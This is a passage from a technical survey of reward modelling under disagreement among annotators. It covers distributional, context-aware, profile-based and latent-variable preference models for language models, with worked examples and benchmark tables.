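- a at 11 against b at 0: a wins
- a at 11 against b at 10: a wins

The four cases are equally likely, so the model would predict that a wins 75% of the time when it actually always wins. The mean-and-variance version would do worse, predicting 56% from means of 6 and 5 and standard deviations of 5.

Training would therefore push the model away from the true utilities, because they predict the labels badly. The loss is lower if all of a's distribution lies above all of b's, and two narrow distributions achieve that. The learned spread for a would then be small even though the two camps value it 10 points apart. DPL learns independent distributions that reproduce the win rates as well as possible, and these need not match the distribution of anyone's utilities. A narrow distribution shows that a response wins and loses predictably,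 but people may still value that response differently.

The synthetic test hardly exercised this weakness, because only 4% of its comparisons were between two options with random utilities. These were the options above 0.8, and the same coin flip set all their utilities. When two of them were compared, the larger won on one side of the coin and tied at zero on the other, so its true win rate was 75%. Independent draws from the true distributions would give 62.5%. In every other comparison, at least one option had a fixed utility, so assuming independence did no harm.

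A wide distribution is also ambiguous, because it may reflect two firm camps or annotators who guess. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices on a single pair cannot separate these cases, and DPL can infer more only by assuming that a pattern across many pairs comes from independent draws. In the earlier example of two populations that split evenly on every pair of three responses, DPL would receive the same data from both and have no pattern to use. Any distribution would fit, as long as all three responses shared it. The categorical version's entropy bonus would then favour the widest, so its output would reflect a training setting rather than any fact about the annotators.

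### Tests on real disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-variance loss on datasets with several human labels per pair. They asked whether a model could predict individual choices, and whether it could pick out the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. For the latter they used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. All the models in the table started from Llama-3-8B:

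| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Unlike the single score, the original loss detected some disagreement, but its predictions of individual choices on MultiPref were only a little better than guessing. The revised loss drops the assumption that the two utilities are independent and subtracts 2ρσ_Aσ_B from the variance of their difference, where ρ is their correlation. It also uses the annotators' ties and their distinction between slight and significant preferences, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

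The correction also doesn't solve the problem of the two camps. Zhang and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. In the example where one camp values the pair at 1 and 0 and the other at 11 and 10, nobody would call it a tie, so ρ would be 0 although the true correlation is 1.

Independence alone probably doesn't explain the low accuracy either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same formula on the share of annotators who chose each response. The spread made little difference to accuracy. After training on MultiPref, the model scored 73.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, and 57.7% against 59.3% on a second benchmark, PPE-P.

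Fang and colleagues see a different fault, which is that comparisons determine neither the zero point of the utilities, as with Bradley–Terry scores, nor their scale. The predicted choices stay the same if every mean and standard deviation doubles. Doubling the means and standard deviations across a whole dataset doesn't affect r² or the order of the quantile scores. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so doubling them for only some prompts would change r² without changing the loss. The Anthropic data are an extreme case because each conversation has only two responses. The labels for one conversation can determine at most the ratio inside Φ, and the split between mean and spread then depends on how the network generalizes from other conversations.

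Fang and colleagues' remedy adds two yes-or-no labels to each response, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. With the bars at 0 and 1, a response that passes the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the low bar only 69% of the time, its mean would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be 2. They proved that two such labels determine the mean and standard deviation for every response.

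With anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% on RewardBench and 58.2% on PPE-P, still below Bradley–Terry on PPE-P. When trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, it beat Bradley–Terry on both benchmarks (83.8% against 79.4%, and 61.4% against 60.9%). None of the baselines received the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from the added information about quality in those labels and not from a better estimate of spread. The anchors also came from automatic judges, whose scores are weak evidence of how much people disagree. Anchors from several human annotators per response would be closer to what DPL was designed to measure.

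The same experiments give some support to scoring responses cautiously, by a lower quantile of their predicted utilities. When a reward model picked the best of several responses, using lower quantiles led to choices that a separate, stronger reward model rated higher on average. This suggests that a wide spread of predicted utilities can be a sign of an unreliable score, but a single automatic rating can't show whether the choices served people who disagree.

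*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested how well disagreement can be predicted from the text. It found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance, but the models often underestimated the opposition on items that split people into opposing sides, where a warning matters most. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks and reports that they appear more often on responses with stronger human disagreement.

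### Who holds which view

Even a rough estimate of spread can help a developer find prompts that need attention. Zhang and colleagues trained a related model on annotators' 1-to-5 ratings and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges chatbots' answers, by how divisive the answers were. They read the 50 most divisive prompts and found 21 where some chatbots had complied with a request that others refused. The judge favored compliance in all 21. A developer could remove such prompts or write an explicit rule for them.

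Choosing a response for a particular user is harder, because DPL describes each response separately. Suppose half the users value a blunt answer at 1 and the other half value it at 0, and the same is true of a gentle answer. The same people might like both answers, in which case half the users get nothing from either, or each half might like a different answer, in which case offering both would satisfy everyone. The utility distributions are the same in both cases. The comparisons are also the same if annotators who value both answers equally pick at random, because the labels then split evenly in both cases. A user who liked the blunt answer would also like the gentle one in the first case but not in the second, and the developer can't tell from the distributions which case applies.

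## Stating the context: context-aware preference models

A developer can tell from a spread of utilities that people disagree about a response, but not which of them would like it. A developer who knows something about the person or the task behind each label can give that information to the reward model. A context-aware reward model takes a prompt, a response and a short description, such as "the user is a doctor", and its score can change with the description. Two labels that contradict each other in a pooled dataset can then both be correct.

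*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into choosing a context and then judging the responses under it. The context can be a criterion, a scenario or a profile of the user. The user can state it, a developer can put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), or a language model can infer it from the user's past choices.

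The researchers borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most preference labels are not basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question on where the user lives.

### Splitting the error in two

In the paper's notation, an intent is what the user wants, and the utility of a response depends on the intent. A prompt reveals only part of the intent, so an annotator has to guess the rest. A context z is extra information that narrows the guess. Formally, the contexts divide all possible intents into groups that don't overlap.

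Now take two responses, A and B. Let Δ_z be the true utility of A minus that of B in context z, and let p_z be the true probability of that context given the prompt. The overall gap between the responses is the average

Δ = sum over z of p_z × Δ_z

A model has its own estimates of both quantities, p′_z and Δ′_z, and combines them in the same way to get Δ′. Adding and subtracting the sum of p_z × Δ′_z splits the model's error into two parts:

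Δ − Δ′ = sum of p_z × (Δ_z − Δ′_z) + sum of (p_z − p′_z) × Δ′_z

Errors with opposite signs can cancel, so taking absolute values inside the sums gives an upper bound:

|Δ − Δ′| ≤ sum of p_z × |Δ_z − Δ′_z| + sum of |p_z − p′_z| × |Δ′_z|

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences within each context. The second is the error in inferring the context, where a mistake counts for more when the model predicts a large gap between the responses.

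Suppose that doctors and patients send the same medical question. Response A is technical and response B is plain.

| | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| True share of users | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Estimated share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True gap (A minus B) | 2 | −3 |
| Estimated gap | 1.8 | −2.5 |

The true overall gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so A is better on average. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.35, so the model picks B. The error is 0.85. In the bound, prediction error within contexts contributes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29, and error in inferring the context contributes 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.86, for a total of 1.15.

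The bound exceeds the error because the two mistakes about the gaps almost cancel. Correcting only the shares would give 0.51, which is almost exactly right, while correcting only the gaps would give −0.5, and the model would still pick B. So this developer would gain more from finding out who sends the question than from collecting more comparisons.

When there is one true context and the model predicts a single context, the second part of the bound is the difference between the estimated gaps in those two contexts. A wrong prediction therefore adds nothing to the bound if the estimated gap is the same size and in favour of the same response in both.

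The bound takes expected utility as the target, which an ordinary pooled fit can miss because it follows the Borda count. Recording the context can make expected utility possible to estimate. In the earlier example of students who chose with Bradley–Terry noise, a developer who knew each student's income could fit the two groups separately, find gaps of −1 and 10 in favour of the grant information, and average them to get its true lead, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. The gap of 10 would be hard to measure, though, because students with such a strong preference pick the essay tips only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The calculation also puts the two groups' utilities on one scale by assuming that a gap of a given size leads to the same rate of slips in both.

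The split between error in inferring the context and error in predicting the preference depends on how specific the contexts are. With no context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error comes from predicting preferences for an ambiguous prompt. At the other extreme, if the context named the preferred response, prediction would be trivial, but choosing the right context would be as hard as writing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses. If so, it might be more useful for annotators to describe contexts than to rank responses to ambiguous prompts.

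### A dataset of reversed preferences

The approach works only if reward models respond to the context they are given. Many datasets can't test this because the same response wins whatever the context. Preference Bench, for example, supplies a written criterion for each comparison. But Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, matches 89.4% of the labels without the criterion and 91.5% with it.

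Pitis and colleagues therefore built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, in which each pair of responses comes with two contexts that favour opposite responses. A model that ignores the context can't do better than 50%. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The dataset states the context in two forms:

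| | Favours the first response | Favours the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Uses verified nutritional facts and historical data | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
| Scenario | A student is writing a project for a nutrition class | A student is preparing for a business studies competition |

The researchers started with 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses for each prompt, then rejected weak samples. For each remaining criterion, it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without mentioning it. After another round of filtering, 10,167 paired samples remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

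The researchers checked the labels by judging 100 comparisons with criteria and 100 with scenarios themselves, without seeing the labels. Their judgments matched the labels for 97% of the comparisons with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the stated contexts, although the judges had designed the dataset and the samples were meant to be easy once the context was known. The check provides no evidence that real users disagree in these ways.

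The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo ruled out criteria such as the level of detail, as well as direct opposites such as conciseness and elaboration. Yet differing tastes in length were among the most frequent causes of disagreement in the human labels examined in *Diverging Preferences*. Many of the criteria in RPR describe qualities that few people would object to. For example, *MiCRo* (2025), which reuses the dataset, lists a criterion for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. Such criteria test whether a model can change its priorities, which is easier than learning that one reader dislikes what another enjoys.

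### What models did with a stated context in 2024

Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 comparisons, roughly 20,000 from RPR and the rest from a general dataset with vague contexts such as "Overall quality". The table compares the resulting model, Mistral CARM, with three others. None of the four models was trained on Multifaceted Bench, a separate synthetic dataset that uses system prompts as contexts.

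| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

All four models used the context, and all did better when given a criterion than when they had to infer it from a scenario. Mistral CARM's lead on RPR is partly due to training on the same kind of data, so its gain of about 11 points over Mistral RM on Multifaceted Bench is a better measure of what it learned about context in general.

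The gain was much smaller on real human choices. The researchers took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-4 to infer a likely criterion for each vote from the prompt and the two responses. This raised Mistral CARM's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%, which could be chance. When GPT-4 also knew which response the user had chosen, its criteria raised accuracy to 90.9%. But a criterion written to explain a known choice can hint at the answer, much like a context that names the preferred response. The small first gain fits the error bound, which allows a model to judge well under a given context and still predict users poorly if nobody knows which context applied.

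Two unusual instructions tested whether models would follow a context that conflicted with their normal judgment. The first described the task as a game of nonsense and asked for random ratings, so a model that followed it should have agreed with the original labels 50% of the time. The second asked for higher ratings for poor responses, so agreement should have fallen well below 50%.

| Model | Random ratings: Chatbot Arena | Random ratings: Preference Bench | Reversed ratings: Chatbot Arena | Reversed ratings: Preference Bench |
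|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 54.3% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

The smaller Llama model hardly changed its ratings when asked to reverse them. Without context, it had agreed with 72.7% of the Chatbot Arena labels and 88.3% of those in Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings changed much more, but fell short of a complete reversal, which would have lowered its agreement to 28% and 15%. Its near-perfect results for random ratings may overstate its ability, because it may have given both responses the same low rating, and the researchers broke ties at random.

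Although the test uses silly instructions, it exposes a practical risk. When a reward model's usual standard of quality and the context favour the same response, a developer can't tell which of them determined the model's choice. Synthetic training data can hide the same problem, since a response labelled as more polite may simply be better written. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses this by scoring every response with two kinds of judge, only one of which receives the criterion. It uses the scores to remove situations in which the criterion makes no difference, then checks whether the criterion explains which response won each remaining pair.

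Later reward models have made written instructions central to their design. *RewardAnything* (2025) accepts any written principle as input, including combinations of criteria with priorities, and provides a benchmark that tests whether reward models adapt to such principles. *RLBFF* (2025) adds PrincipleBench, a test based on human annotations, with 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a stated principle and the other doesn't. The principles concern faults such as repetition, missing information and awkward phrasing. Using human annotations avoids synthetic labels, but checking a response for repetition takes much less judgment than guessing what a particular user would like.

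### Newer models and preferences that don't fit the situation

The accuracy figures above are for models from 2024. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tests newer models on a related problem, which is whether they follow a user's known preference only when it fits the situation. The benchmark contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's request and stored preference are the same in both situations of a pair, but the model should follow the preference in only one.

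For instance, one user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user has enough credit for it in one situation, but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the other. Models either chose from four prepared replies or wrote their own.

When choosing a reply, Claude Opus 5 was right in both situations in 66.4% of pairs, GPT-6 Astra in 57.9% and Grok 4.6 in 23.6%. The other five models scored between 54% and 60%. When the eight models wrote their own replies, they succeeded in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, mainly because they followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the correct prepared reply both times. But when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop.

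A stricter instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate for written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering the stored preferences by topic would not have solved the problem. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs, since coffee is relevant to a coffee order either way.

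These rates can't be compared with the RPR results, because in RPR only the context determines the right answer, while in PairPref a stored preference can conflict with the situation. The situations are also synthetic, and a language model graded the written replies. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed almost completely about when the preference applied, but they saw revised versions of the situations.

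Even so, the results show a weakness in using a fixed profile as the context. A model can follow an accurate profile and still give an answer that is wrong for the task. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) used language models to extract criteria from preference data and found a similar pattern, in which a criterion could count in a response's favour in some cases and against it in others.

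### Writing a profile from past choices

A profile can spare users from explaining themselves in every prompt. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five simulated users. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile for each and used it to label the RPR test set. In a separate step, it received some of each simulated user's choices and tried to reconstruct the profile. The researchers then gave the reconstructed profile to Mistral CARM and measured how well it predicted the user's other choices:

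| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two choices gave about 85% of the benefit of the true profile. Users whose tastes ran against the model's defaults gained the most. For one user who liked creative, story-like answers, accuracy rose from 31.3% without a profile to 76.4% with 32 choices. For another, who valued practicality, inclusivity and several other things, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

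Real users are probably harder to describe than the simulated ones. The same language model invented the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from those choices. The researchers started with 20 simulated users, dropped four because swapping the order of the responses changed their choices too often, and then selected five that differed clearly from one another. This process would have excluded people who contradict themselves or resemble other users.

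Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, use choices by real people. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two responses the user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It tries this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
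2. The language model writes a profile based on those explanations.
3. With the profile as a guide, the method selects the most informative past choices and adds them to the prompt as examples.

The first step is needed because a single choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. Testing each explanation on other choices eliminates some of the bad ones, although a wrong explanation can still predict those choices correctly.

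The researchers assembled PersonalRewardBench from 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts on which personal taste seemed likely to matter, and pairs on which five automatic judges disagreed. These filters make the benchmark difficult by design, so low scores are normal.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, used the same benchmark to test a system that writes a new profile for each request, turns it into a weighted scoring guide, and grades the responses with that guide. For one PRISM user's request for music, the guide gave creativity and variety 10 points each out of 100. The guide for the same user's question about moral responsibility left out both and gave 15 points to philosophical engagement.

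P-GenRM learns to do this in three stages. It first imitates evaluations by OpenAI's o3 model, filtered by rejection sampling. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the response that the user chose and a smaller one for covering the user's stated wishes. The last stage gradually adds harder comparisons. At test time, the system can also average several scoring attempts and include scores based on the preferences of similar users. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B:

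| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no profile | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Untrained judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Trained reward model, no profile | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 repeated scorings and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The standard errors are around 2 points on Chatbot Arena and below 1 point on PRISM. SynthesizeMe clearly helped the untrained judge, but a reward model trained on similar people's choices did better without information about the individual. Adding SynthesizeMe to that reward model made no reliable difference. Preferences shared among a service's users seem to explain more than these short profiles do, even on data selected for disagreement.

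P-GenRM beat the trained reward model without a profile by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. The published ablations remove stages of training but not the profile, so some of this gain may come from P-GenRM's training or from reasoning before it scores. But the number of past choices did matter. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two, P-GenRM did worse than the reward model without a profile, so a developer might do better to start new users without one.

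Writing a profile for each request also seemed to work better than using a fixed one. With o3 as the judge, SynthesizeMe, which uses a fixed profile, reached 67.7% on Chatbot Arena and 58.5% on PRISM, while P-GenRM's prompting method, which writes one for each request, reached 69.1% and 63.9%. But P-GenRM's prompt also has a place for the user's own statement of what they want, which PRISM collected and SynthesizeMe doesn't use. That could explain part of the larger gain on PRISM.

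Zhang and colleagues then trained a chatbot with P-GenRM's scores. Three language models rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well its responses suited individual users. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.35, while a model almost nine times its size without this training averaged 3.16. None of the users rated the responses themselves.

### Wrong and generic profiles

A profile can improve predictions without describing the user accurately. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each profile strongly matched its user's statement. Of the profiles written by a 70-billion-parameter model, 56.1% did. But when they paired profiles with random users, about 46% to 47% still matched. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from descriptions that would fit many people, such as a liking for clear and balanced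 answers.

The profiles in SynthesizeMe also showed no sign of helping a 70-billion-parameter judge on Chatbot Arena. Its accuracy was 56.7% without any personal information, 53.7% with the profile alone, and 62.0% with examples of past choices, whether or not it also had the profile. The confidence intervals are about 4 points either way, so the drop with the profile alone may be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter judge did gain from profiles alone.

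Reward models that read a user's past choices may largely ignore which answers the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to read a user's earlier comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history. The swapped history describes someone with opposite tastes, but about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models had apparently learned to use other clues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. In the same experiments, PLUS, a method that trains a model to write summaries of the history, was only 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate than a reward model without personalization. The tests used simulated users and models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may use a history better.

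A developer could also build the profile from demographics, but this invites stereotypes and doesn't seem to help much. Ryan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter judge predicted PRISM users' choices with 53.9% accuracy when given their demographics and 54.4% when given no information about them, although demographics improved smaller judges' accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Zhang and colleagues tested o3 on part of PRISM and found that demographics raised accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the user's own instructions about style and content.

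Preferences from similar users helped P-GenRM only as a supplement to the person's own choices. When the model used only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%.

Written profiles have a practical advantage over numerical user variables, the usual alternative, because people can read them. A user who finds the sentence "prefers simple explanations" in their profile can object to it. This matters more if the profile works well, since a system that learns what each user most wants to hear may become more sycophantic, as Ryan and colleagues warn. They recommend making the influence of personalization visible and enforcing ethical rules separately from the personalized reward.

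### When users don't state their context

Few people begin a request by describing their job, purpose and tastes. Ryan and colleagues point out that many users find it hard to write good prompts, and that some may not know their preferences well enough to describe them. A profile built from past choices can't fully make up for this, because it captures a person's stable traits but often misses changes in the task.

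The error formula suggests that a system that remains unsure of the context can estimate how likely each plausible context is and average the scores, weighted by those estimates. In the medical example, it would need to know that 70% of the people who send the question are doctors. But the average can favour a response that suits one group badly. Patients prefer the plain answer by 3, but even a system with perfect estimates would give them the technical one.

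Asking whether the user is a doctor would avoid this, but the user would have to answer an extra question. By the same logic as the bound, the question is worth asking only when the user's reply would change which response is better. If doctors and patients both preferred the plain answer, the system could give it without asking.

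## Inferring the user from a few choices

A system can also learn about a user from their choices rather than from a written description. It can ask the user to choose between a few pairs of responses, or use past choices, and summarize these choices as a set of numbers that the reward model receives as an extra input. Researchers call this summary a latent user variable because nobody observes it directly.

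### Two users and one comparison

Suppose Anna and Ben both like answers to be detailed and warm. Anna gives detail a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2, while Ben's weights are the other way round. Their scores for four responses are:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

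If both follow the Bradley–Terry model, Anna picks A over B 95% of the time and Ben does so 5% of the time. If a system starts by treating Anna and Ben as equally likely to be the one typing, a single choice of A raises the probability that it is Anna to 95%. A choice between C and D would not help identify the user, because both pick C 95% of the time.

This calculation takes the features, their values and the two sets of weights as known. A developer who has only text and labels must learn all of these from the data.

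### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with two neural networks. An encoder turns a user's labelled pairs into a probability distribution over a latent variable z, and a decoder scores responses given a value of z. Variational preference learning (VPL) predicts a choice in five steps:

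1. A language model converts each response in the user's history, together with its prompt, into a vector.
2. A small network combines the two vectors of each pair with the user's label.
3. An attention layer merges the results for all the pairs into a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z. Uninformative answers should lead to a wide distribution.
4. The program draws a value of z from this distribution.
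5. The decoder takes z and the vectors of two new responses and returns a score for each. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted choice.

Training adjusts both networks to maximize, on average over users and comparisons,

log P(the user's choice | prompt, responses, z) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-probability, except that the scores now depend on z. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user and p is a fixed prior, normally a standard bell curve in every dimension. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing each user with an arbitrary code. The β here is separate from the one in policy training. When it equals 1, as in the original formula, the expression is a lower bound on the log of the choice's average probability over all values of z, which is impractical to compute exactly.

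To train a policy, the developer draws values of z from the prior, gives each one to the policy as an input, and rewards the policy according to the decoder's scores for that value. The policy therefore learns a range of behaviours. When a new user labels a few pairs, the encoder infers their z, and the policy adapts without further training.

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards of vastly different sizes, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. The sizes can differ this much because, if a user's labels never contradict each other, score gaps of 5 and 50 predict them about equally well. The researchers replaced each score with the average probability, given the same z, that the option would beat others from the data. If one user's scores for three responses are 5, 0 and −5 and another's are 50, 0 and −50, the new rewards are about 1, 0.5 and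 0 for both.

The result is a Borda count for a single user. It improved success rates in a simulated navigation task, but like a ranking, it discards most of the information about how strongly each user feels.

Some comparisons reveal more about a user than others, so VPL can also select which pairs to ask about, choosing the set whose labels would give the most information about z. In the example above, a choice between A and B provides about 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to tell Anna from Ben, and a choice between C and D provides none. In a simulated control test, selecting queries this way took half as many questions to match the performance of random queries.

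### Tests on simulated users

One of the robot tasks was to put a bowl where the user wanted it. Five simulated users ranked five locations, and most of them liked the desk best. A standard reward model learned the majority's ranking, while VPL recovered all five users' rankings. VPL also clearly beat the standard model with 100 simulated users, although five locations allow only 120 possible rankings.

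For language models, Poddar and colleagues used two datasets. In the first, two users agree about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagree about the middle two. The second comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user prefers the response with the higher score on one quality. The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice, with DPL for comparison:

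| Test | Language model | Bradley–Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two qualities | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two qualities | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four qualities | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The researchers had removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed, so a single score was unlikely to do much better than 50%. VPL stayed ahead of Bradley–Terry when they flipped a quarter of the labels in each user's history, and fell to the same level when they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user. When all users had the same preferences, VPL reached 77.2% and Bradley–Terry 77.0%, so personalization did no harm.

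The UltraFeedback histories came from a fixed pool of pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The encoder therefore had to infer a user's preferences from choices between familiar pairs, which is easier than inferring them from arbitrary past choices.

### When the decoder ignores the latent variable

VPL's training objective doesn't force the decoder to use z, so training can end in posterior collapse. The encoder then returns the prior for every user, which reduces the penalty to zero, and the decoder becomes an ordinary reward model with one score per response.

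Training can favor collapse because encoding information about the user can increase the loss more than that information reduces it. If users split evenly on a pair, the best single score gives a log-loss of 0.69, so knowing the user perfectly can reduce the loss on that comparison by at most 0.69. Suppose the encoder describes the user with one normally distributed number that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its KL divergence from the standard normal distribution is 0.82, and at β = 1 this full amount is added to the loss.

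A smaller β reduces the penalty on the description, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested VPL with values of β from 0.0000003 to 0.00003 on their own version of the UltraFeedback data. They counted a dimension of z as active if its mean varied noticeably between users. With four qualities, no dimension was active at any setting. With two qualities and a 3-billion-parameter model, 0% of dimensions were active at the smallest β, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the largest.

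They suggest two other causes. Noisy choices about complicated text make z unreliable early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, and can often predict the choice from those alone.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), invents an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of the history. When VPL worked on the pets data, this swap reversed the sign of the mean of z and left its spread alone. When z had collapsed, the swap changed nothing. SPL makes three changes to encourage the first pattern:

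- It adds a small penalty that falls to zero when the means for the user and the opposite point in opposite directions and their spreads match. If the encoder ignores the labels, the two means are the same and the part of the penalty that compares them is at its maximum.
- It transforms the bell curve into a more flexible distribution. Half the difference between the encoder's outputs for the user and the opposite controls how the transformation shifts z, and half their sum controls how it stretches z. This keeps information about which response won separate from information about what the pairs contained.
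- It uses z to scale and shift the response vector in the decoder, so that z can have more influence when it is informative.

With an 8-billion-parameter model and β at the middle setting, the results were:

| Method | Two qualities: accuracy | Active share of z | Four qualities: accuracy | Active share of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
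| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

SPL clearly helped with four qualities and added about one point with two. These accuracies aren't comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. With two qualities, a single score reaches 63% here and about 50% in their work, so the two versions of the data evidently differ in how often users agree.

In the VPL result for two qualities, almost all of z was active, yet VPL predicted choices no better than a model without z. A latent variable can vary between users because it records which questions they answered instead of what they chose. Similarly, the reward models described earlier kept most of their predictions after researchers swapped the labels in the history. A developer therefore needs to check both that z varies and that it improves predictions.

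The swap penalty alone doesn't explain SPL's gain. With four qualities and the larger model, z stayed collapsed when Kim and Kim added only the penalty to VPL (57.2%). Adding only the flexible distribution gave 59.1%, and adding both gave 62.1%. Learning from a user's opposite is also odd, since someone who really reversed all of the user's choices would prefer the wrong answer to every factual question.

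### User types

VPL allows z to take any value. Other methods make stronger assumptions about how users differ, which can reduce the number of labels they need if the assumptions are roughly right.

One option is to assume that each person belongs to one of a fixed number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues, who studied what rankings can identify, adapted DPO to this assumption with expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures. It alternates between two steps:

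1. Given the current policy for each type, estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type.
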